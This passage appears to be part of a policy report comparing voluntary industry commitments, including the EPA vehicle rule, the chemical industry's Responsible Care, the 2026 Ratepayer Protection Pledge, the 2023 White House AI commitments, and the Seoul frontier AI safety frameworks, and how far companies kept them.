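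The EPA and the Department of Transportation issued the final rule on 1 April 2010, after taking public comments. By model year 2016 new cars and light trucks had to average 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. A fleet that reached this through fuel economy alone would average 35.5 miles per gallon in laboratory tests. The EPA could seek fines and refuse to certify vehicles. Companies that did better than required could bank or trade credits.

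According to the EPA's annual data, the average real-world fuel economy of new vehicles rose from 22.3 miles per gallon in model year 2011, just before the rule began, to 24.7 in 2016. The companies complied in part with credits from earlier years. Expensive gasoline probably contributed to the rise at first, but fuel economy held up after gasoline became cheaper and buyers moved to larger vehicles, which suggests that the rule also had an effect.

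This agreement changed conduct most clearly of the three, but mostly because of the law, which allowed the EPA to issue limits without the carmakers' support. The agreement mainly saved time and avoided lawsuits. Binding rules can also be undone. The first Trump administration weakened later standards in 2020, and in 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel economy standards to zero.

### Responsible Care and promises without penalties

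Researchers have measured the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more carefully than those of most voluntary programs, though it was not a White House agreement. The industry's US trade association adopted it in 1988, less than four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on pollution, safety and emergency planning. In the program's first decade, the association did not require outside audits or expel members for poor performance.

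In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by the plants themselves, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and tracked the difference over time.

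Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. Companies that polluted relatively heavily were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join to benefit from the program's reputation and leave the work to others.

The main weakness of such comparisons is that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from nonmembers in ways the data do not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data through 2001. Their result was worse for the program, with members' plants releasing about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable nonmember plants.

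The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut accidents at plants by more than two-thirds. An explosion is expensive for the company, highly visible and damaging to the whole industry, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Lenox and Jennifer Nash also qualified the original finding in a 2003 comparison of four trade association programs. The forest products industry's program, which could expel companies for breaking its rules, did not attract the more polluting ones.

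AI developers' incentives may differ in the same way. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face embarrasses the company responsible, so competitors have some reason to help each other prevent another. But fewer people would notice if a company shortened its testing of an unreleased model.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The closest precedent for the September 2026 accord came from the same White House six months earlier and concerned electricity. AI companies use huge amounts of it at the data centers where they train and run their models. Utilities spread many of the costs of new power plants and transmission lines across all their customers, so households can end up paying for those built to serve data centers, including data centers that never open.

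On 4 March 2026 executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge at a White House meeting that Johnson also attended. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies made five promises:

1. They would build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
2. They would pay for the power lines and other delivery upgrades their data centers need.
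3. They would negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them whether or not they used the power.
4. They would hire and train local workers.
5. They would work with grid operators and, when possible, offer their backup generators during shortages.

Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX made the most specific promise that day, saying xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* includes her promise and a remark by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the signers were making themselves accountable to the President and the public.

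The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) provides no way to enforce the companies' pledge. It says they "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, but its two operative paragraphs only declare the pledge national policy and record that seven companies accepted it. They set no deadline, penalty or duty to report.

There was a threat behind the pledge, mostly from outside Washington. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, worth $156 billion in potential investment. Legislators in 11 states had proposed temporary bans by March. At the signing, Trump acknowledged the political problem and said that data centers "need some P.R. help", according to Inside Climate News. A senior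 official told KTNV that the pledge was a more practical way to achieve the same goal than legislation, which was slow and "a very blunt tool".

Seven large technology companies had already told three Senate Democrats in January that they would pay for more of their energy. *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, noted that there was little to enforce those promises. In the model's terms, the pledge may have added little to what the companies were already prepared to do.

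The pledge also committed them to something they could not fully deliver, because state regulators set most household electricity rates. For this reason, Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School said the pledge "does nothing to help consumers," according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. The administration responded by recruiting the other parties, and on 23 July Trump announced that governors, utilities and data center developers had joined. Fortune (2026) reported 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. The count later passed 300 organizations, according to the White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, which says the signers deliver about 80 percent of the power used by American homes and businesses.

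### What the pledge has delivered

The White House page gives the number of signers and of people they serve, but no figures for power plants built, grid upgrades paid for or household costs avoided. The administration has credited the pledge with several agreements between utilities and technology companies, but Latitude Media found that all of them predated the pledge. In Michigan, for example, the utility DTE Energy forecast that a contract with Google would bring customers $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years. Georgia Power had frozen its rates in July 2025, eight months before the pledge was signed.

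Utilities had also asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases by late July 2026. Data centers are only partly responsible, since utilities also pay for storm protection, fuel and replacing old equipment. The companies' guarantee is hard to test as well as enforce, because the cost of serving data centers is hard to separate from the cost of serving everyone else, as Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media.

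State action is a better measure, because a state rule can require data centers to pay what was pledged. Klaus and MacCarthy surveyed the states in July for the Brookings Institution, which discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

| State | What it had done by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Created a separate rate class in November 2025 for users of 25 megawatts or more. They must pay at least 85 percent of contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 percent of generation costs, even if they do not use the power, under contracts of at least 14 years |
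| Ohio | Required large users to pay up-front costs and reimburse the utility for all construction costs |
| Texas | Required large users to pay the up-front cost of connecting to the grid, but rejected separate rates |
| California | Ordered a study of whether data centers shift costs to others |
| Georgia | Considered a ban on passing data centers' costs to other customers, but did not pass it |
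| Pennsylvania | Announced standards in June that include the full cost of new generation, and sought a law to back them |

Virginia's rule predates the pledge by four months and is one of the strictest, but its minimum payment for generation is well below the "full cost" in the pledge. Latitude Media counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed special rates for large users, and said the pledge largely copied them. The pledge may still help by making it harder for a signer to oppose such rates in other states.

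The largest measured costs are in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. At auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, and utilities pass the charges on to all their customers. The July auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, reached the maximum price allowed and still fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what PJM needed (S&P Global, *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap*, 2026). PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's cost, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, to data centers (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026).

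The July auction is not a fair test of whether the companies will supply their own electricity, because it took place only four months after the signing and a new power plant takes years to build. But households must still pay the charges, and the pledge has no mechanism for refunding them.

PJM is trying to recover some of the cost through binding rules. It plans a special purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years, and wants to charge the large users whose growth created the shortage for it. The idea began with a January agreement between the administration and the region's governors, which EPA (2026) said would bring more than $15 billion in new power plants. On 29 September, the day of the AI lunch, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission largely accepted PJM's plan but suspended it for five months to settle some of the terms. PJM (2026) now aims to start the purchase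 on 1 March 2027.

The purchase may shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The drop comes from utilities lowering their forecasts of demand from large users, not from power plants that the signers have built. PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in each area rather than the data centers, so state rules will still decide how much households pay.

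Congress has also taken up the pledge. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he wanted to put it "into statute". The committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52–0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*, and the House passed the bill on 16 September.

The bill is much weaker than the promise it came from. It would require each state regulator to consider a standard under which large users pay the full added cost of serving them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. The regulator could then reject the standard. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, told colleagues that the bills before them did not "go far enough", according to E&E News' *House committee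 narrows data center energy bill*. Howland's (2026) *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the Act would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states and did not expect the Senate to pass it before the November elections.

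## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is less than a year old, and its main promise will take years to test. The safety promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 have a longer record. Researchers have scored all 16 signers on their promises, and the government made some of those promises legal duties for a time.

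### The meetings and the signers

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden dropped in. The invitation stated Biden's "expectation that companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before release, according to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

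The meeting produced no specific promises. The White House (2023) reported that the group had discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test the systems' safety, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and said they would keep talking to the administration. At the companies' request, officials later held another meeting on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

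Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the startup Inflection announced eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI features.

The official text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, also wanted the commitments to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).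 In the terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the companies were bargaining with a government that openly wanted a law, although Congress was far from certain to pass one.

### What the companies promised

The table lists the eight commitments and how much of each an outsider could check. The last column gives each commitment's average score across all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of whether companies kept their commitments.

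| Commitment | What an outsider could check | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts ("red-teaming") | Whether a company describes such tests, but not how hard the testers tried | 35% |
| 2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether a company has joined a forum, but not what it tells the other members | 53% |
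| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Very little without access to the company | 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward program exists and covers AI | 34% |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them | Whether the marks are there and how easily they come off | 92% |
| 6. Publish a report on each significant new model | Whether the report exists and has the required contents | 64% |
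| 7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | Almost nothing, because nearly any research would count | 55% |
| 8. Use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Almost nothing, because the text sets no amount | 35% |

The sixth commitment is the easiest to check. A company's report on a new model had to cover the model's safety tests, important limitations, and effects on risks such as bias, along with the results of attempts to make it misbehave. But the company could leave out tests of dangerous capabilities if it thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

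The seventh commitment is almost impossible to break. Companies promised to "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, so a company that funded one small privacy project could claim some success.

The third commitment was to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The text was fairly specific: a company had to limit access to people whose jobs required it, store the weights securely and run a program to detect insider threats. But few people outside the company could tell whether it had done so.

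The fifth commitment did not cover AI-generated text. It also applied only to systems a company introduced after developing a way to mark their output, and it set no deadline for doing so.

### Which models the commitments covered

In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models already released, so companies did not have to test products they were already selling.

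It was also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would soon cover almost every major model, because the leading companies were all trying to beat GPT-4. If it meant the day of release, the commitments would not cover a new model that was slightly weaker than the best rival model.

In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, rather than the industry's best. This suited companies such as Salesforce, whose models might never have reached the industry frontier. But a company could still release a cheaper model, weaker than its best, without testing it or reporting on it, even if millions of people used it.

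No one was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a company that publicly promised a safety step and then skipped it. The agency would have a much better chance of winning if the company had failed to publish a promised report than if it had broken a vague promise to "commit generally".

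### How the 2025 study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the official text. For example, they split the commitment on reporting flaws into two questions: whether a company had set up rewards for finding weaknesses in its AI, and whether it had added AI to an existing reward program.

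The researchers made 480 judgments across 16 companies. They read what each company had published up to 31 December 2024 and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

The first two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or about 76 percent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If trained researchers interpreted the commitments differently, company managers could too.

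The average score was 53 percent.

| Signed | Scores, in percent | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

These figures come from the study's item-by-item scores. Its main text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 percent each, but the group and overall averages can be reproduced only with the higher figures.

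Even OpenAI missed five of the 30 items. Wang and colleagues found no public sign that it had a program to detect insider threats, and they did not think it had shown that its trust and safety team had enough authority or resources. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff, which may explain part of its low score.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the kinds of danger in the official list. Amazon did not earn the point for this testing because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what they might do with outside tools. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

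### The best and worst results

Securing model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, whichever of the paper's two figures is used. The abstract gives 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section and tables give 22.9 percent. The figures differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies at zero, but the tables give it a perfect three points. The higher figure is probably the final one, since it fits the overall average of 53 percent.

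A company could score zero here without being careless, because security staff have good reason to keep their defenses secret and some signers developed few models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The highest average was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of the companies made no models that produced either and received the points anyway. A company that received all four points this way gained 13 percentage points on its total score. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 percent, which was still the best result for any commitment.

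Wang and colleagues probably scored companies too harshly on rewards for reporting flaws. They gave one point for setting up new rewards and another for adding AI to an existing program, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta scored 50 percent for doing one of the two. Read literally, the official text required only one. By that reading, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment, a better result than the 34 percent average suggests, but the other half had not taken a step that was cheap, public and easy to prove.

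### The limits of judging by public documents

A score of zero in the study means the researchers found too little public evidence. The company may have done the work without writing about it, and only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything. Companies also could not always disclose what they had told the government or one another in confidence.

A point could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child protection point for working with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

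A company's total also depends on how many questions were used to score each commitment. Public reporting accounted for seven of the 30 points, and rewards for reporting flaws accounted for only two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49 percent and Microsoft would move ahead of Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still lead.

The companies' own accounts of their progress were not much help. Salesforce cited its reward program for finding security flaws but did not say that the program covered its AI. Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information. Wang and colleagues rejected this because the commitment was to tell companies and governments more than the public already knew. They preferred Anthropic's web page, which listed each promise next to what the company had done about it.

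Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also wanted promises suited to each company's business and progress reports, perhaps six months after signing. The Biden administration had partly followed this approach in September 2024, when it obtained separate promises from different companies on sexual images made or shared without consent.

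### Reviews after one year

Journalists and researchers had reached similar conclusions in July 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarize the answers as showing progress on testing, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, inviting reports of flaws or reporting publicly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

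Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer, saw some good practices in how companies handled their own products but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and protecting rights, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*.

That September, David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told a Senate subcommittee that the commitments were positive but "not enough". He recalled that in 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos in the hope that people would spend their time better, and lost the audience to TikTok. The 2023 commitments did not protect signatories from similar losses, because competitors that had not signed were not bound by them.

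At least one part of the study is out of date. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so both would probably gain a point today.

### Did the commitments change what companies did?

Scores from a single date cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. King and Lenox could judge the effect of the chemical industry's program because they followed members' and nonmembers' emissions for years. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and did not score developers that never signed, such as xAI and France's Mistral.

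Companies' actions before they signed suggest that the commitments largely described existing practice. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and published a long report on the model's risks. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft helped found a coalition on labeling the origin of images and video. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined its steering committee in 2024, after signing, but they were also under pressure over fake images during that year of major elections.

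The gap between the two main groups of signers also suggests this. The July signers averaged 24 points more than the September signers, though they had less than eight extra weeks to work on their commitments. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises already fitted the first group's business better. The administration had started with the leading AI developers, which had the most safety staff and the most to test.

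The commitment on reporting flaws has the strongest evidence of a real effect. In October 2023, three months after signing, Google extended its rewards for reporting flaws to generative AI and said this was part of carrying out its White House commitment. Microsoft announced rewards for finding flaws in its Bing chatbot the same month. The companies might have done this anyway, since they already paid for reports of ordinary software bugs, but the timing and Google's explanation make some influence likely.

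Sharing information with the government is harder to classify. Companies committed to it in general terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not give models to a federal testing body until the government created one. Their agreements to share models probably resulted more from the creation of that body than from the commitments.

On this evidence, the commitments changed little at the leading companies, and the changes that followed were easy to make. The commitments may have helped outsiders more, because Wang and colleagues needed a public list of promises to score the companies.

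### Executive Order 14110

The commitments did lead to binding rules for a while. Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023)). Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also reached the companies, through a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government collect information from industry. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models on:

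- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of their safety tests.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

The order addressed a weakness of the voluntary approach. Companies would not describe their security publicly, so the public could not tell whether they had kept their promise to protect model weights. Under the order, they would have to describe it to the government, which could keep it confidential.

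The reporting duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general cutoff was ten times the one Sacks objected to in 2026. It was also above outside estimates for any model on the market when the order was issued, so the order, like the July commitments, was aimed at the next generation of models.

In January 2024 the administration said it had begun to require these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would make companies report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office.

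Trump rescinded the order by Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. CIO Dive reports that he considered the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation. The order's binding requirements had lasted less than 15 months. Nobody revoked the 2023 commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the companies' promises remained in place after their duty to report ended.

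The administration later restored part of what it had repealed, but made it voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" that the government would assess early for national security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that it does not require a license or advance approval. CIO Dive called the order a "striking about-face" and attributed it to the arrival of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

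Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The 2023 commitments, by contrast, were public, so outsiders could compare them with what companies did.

### The federal testing body

The testing body is the main part of Biden's policy that survived. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

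It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies.

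These agreements give the government much more than the 2023 commitments did. The center can test a model before release and keep studying it afterwards. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

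But the companies take part voluntarily, and the center receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. These details come from an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also found that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

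Control of the center has moved toward the White House. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

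Critics fear that the White House could soften or hold back findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, but more money would not help the public judge the companies' promises if the findings stayed secret.

Some work connected with the center still reaches the public. In late October, Scale AI, one of the 2023 signers, published DualChem, a test it developed with the center to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other researchers can study and improve the test, but they still cannot see what the center found in the unreleased models it examined.

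## What international summits and industry forums produced

The White House commitments of 2023 set no deadlines, so a company that had done little could always say it was still working on them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies made a safety promise to be met in about nine months. The summits before and after mostly produced promises without deadlines, so Seoul is a useful test of what a deadline adds.

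### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading developers separately agreed to let governments test new models before release.

Nobody set a date for the testing to begin or defined how much access the testers would get. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access they had agreed to. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. Without an agreed date, it is hard to say whether the other companies were late.

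*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that governments agreed at the Bletchley summit to create national safety institutes and an international panel of scientists to report on the state of AI. The panel, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This commitment is so general that a government could hardly break it.

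The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Nine of the 16 signers were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to:

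1. set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
2. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
3. decide in advance what it would do if a model reached one, including, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
4. report publicly on how it was carrying all this out, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

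One threshold in Anthropic's framework, for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would test new models for this ability, and a model that had it would need stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

The companies chose their own thresholds and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Most of the remaining text repeated the eight American promises of 2023 almost item by item, extending them to companies that had never dealt with the White House.

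### Who met the deadline

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the 16 original signers had published a finished framework. The table combines the publication dates with the list, as of December 2025, in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| What the company did | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
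| Published one between Seoul and the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published a related document, but no framework for severe AI risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four more companies signed after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax had not done so by December 2025.

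The deadline almost certainly prompted some of these frameworks. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025, and xAI released a draft in the same period. It is hard to think of another reason why six companies in three countries would publish within eight days. The Seoul summit deserves less credit for the three frameworks that already existed.

Because the companies had promised a named document by a fixed date, outsiders could also judge them quickly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had grades ready within days. It found that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, and it gave six of those ten an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group's count is stricter than the table's because it also judged what the frameworks contained. Meta was among the ten even though it had published on time.

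Despite the public criticism, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which elements appear in each of the 12 published frameworks. Three of these elements correspond closely to the Seoul promise: thresholds, conditions for stopping a model's release, and conditions for stopping its development.

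The most detailed assessment of the same frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

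The table puts the two sets of results together.

| Company | SaferAI score | Thresholds | Conditions for stopping release | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
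| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 companies that eventually signed had frameworks with all three elements. Each of the six scored at least as high as every company without all three, though Amazon tied with Microsoft.

The median score was 18 percent. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades, so low scores were to be expected. AI companies' current practices are a more useful benchmark. A framework that copied the best of them on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

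No company in the group committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none published estimates of the likelihood or severity of the risks it had identified. Cohere excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research on these dangers too immature.

Like the scores from Wang and colleagues, these scores rate documents, and a company with an impressive framework could still ignore it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, although SaferAI disclosed this. Its rankings also depend on what it chose to measure. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent.

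By 2026 the leading companies were weakening the most demanding part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-minus. All four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

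The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it lets a company revise its approach if it gives reasons. A company can therefore weaken its approach considerably without clearly violating its commitments.

### Two disputes over broken promises

Google released an "experimental" version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected that Google had let the public use the model before explaining how it had been tested, and that the first report gave no details of outside testing.

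Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). In April, it had said that it held back the report because the release was experimental.

Each side can find support in the Seoul text. Companies promised to be open about how they assessed risks, and a report is much less useful if it arrives after the public has started using a model. But they set a deadline only for the framework, which Google had published a year earlier, and did not commit to a report on each model by its release date.

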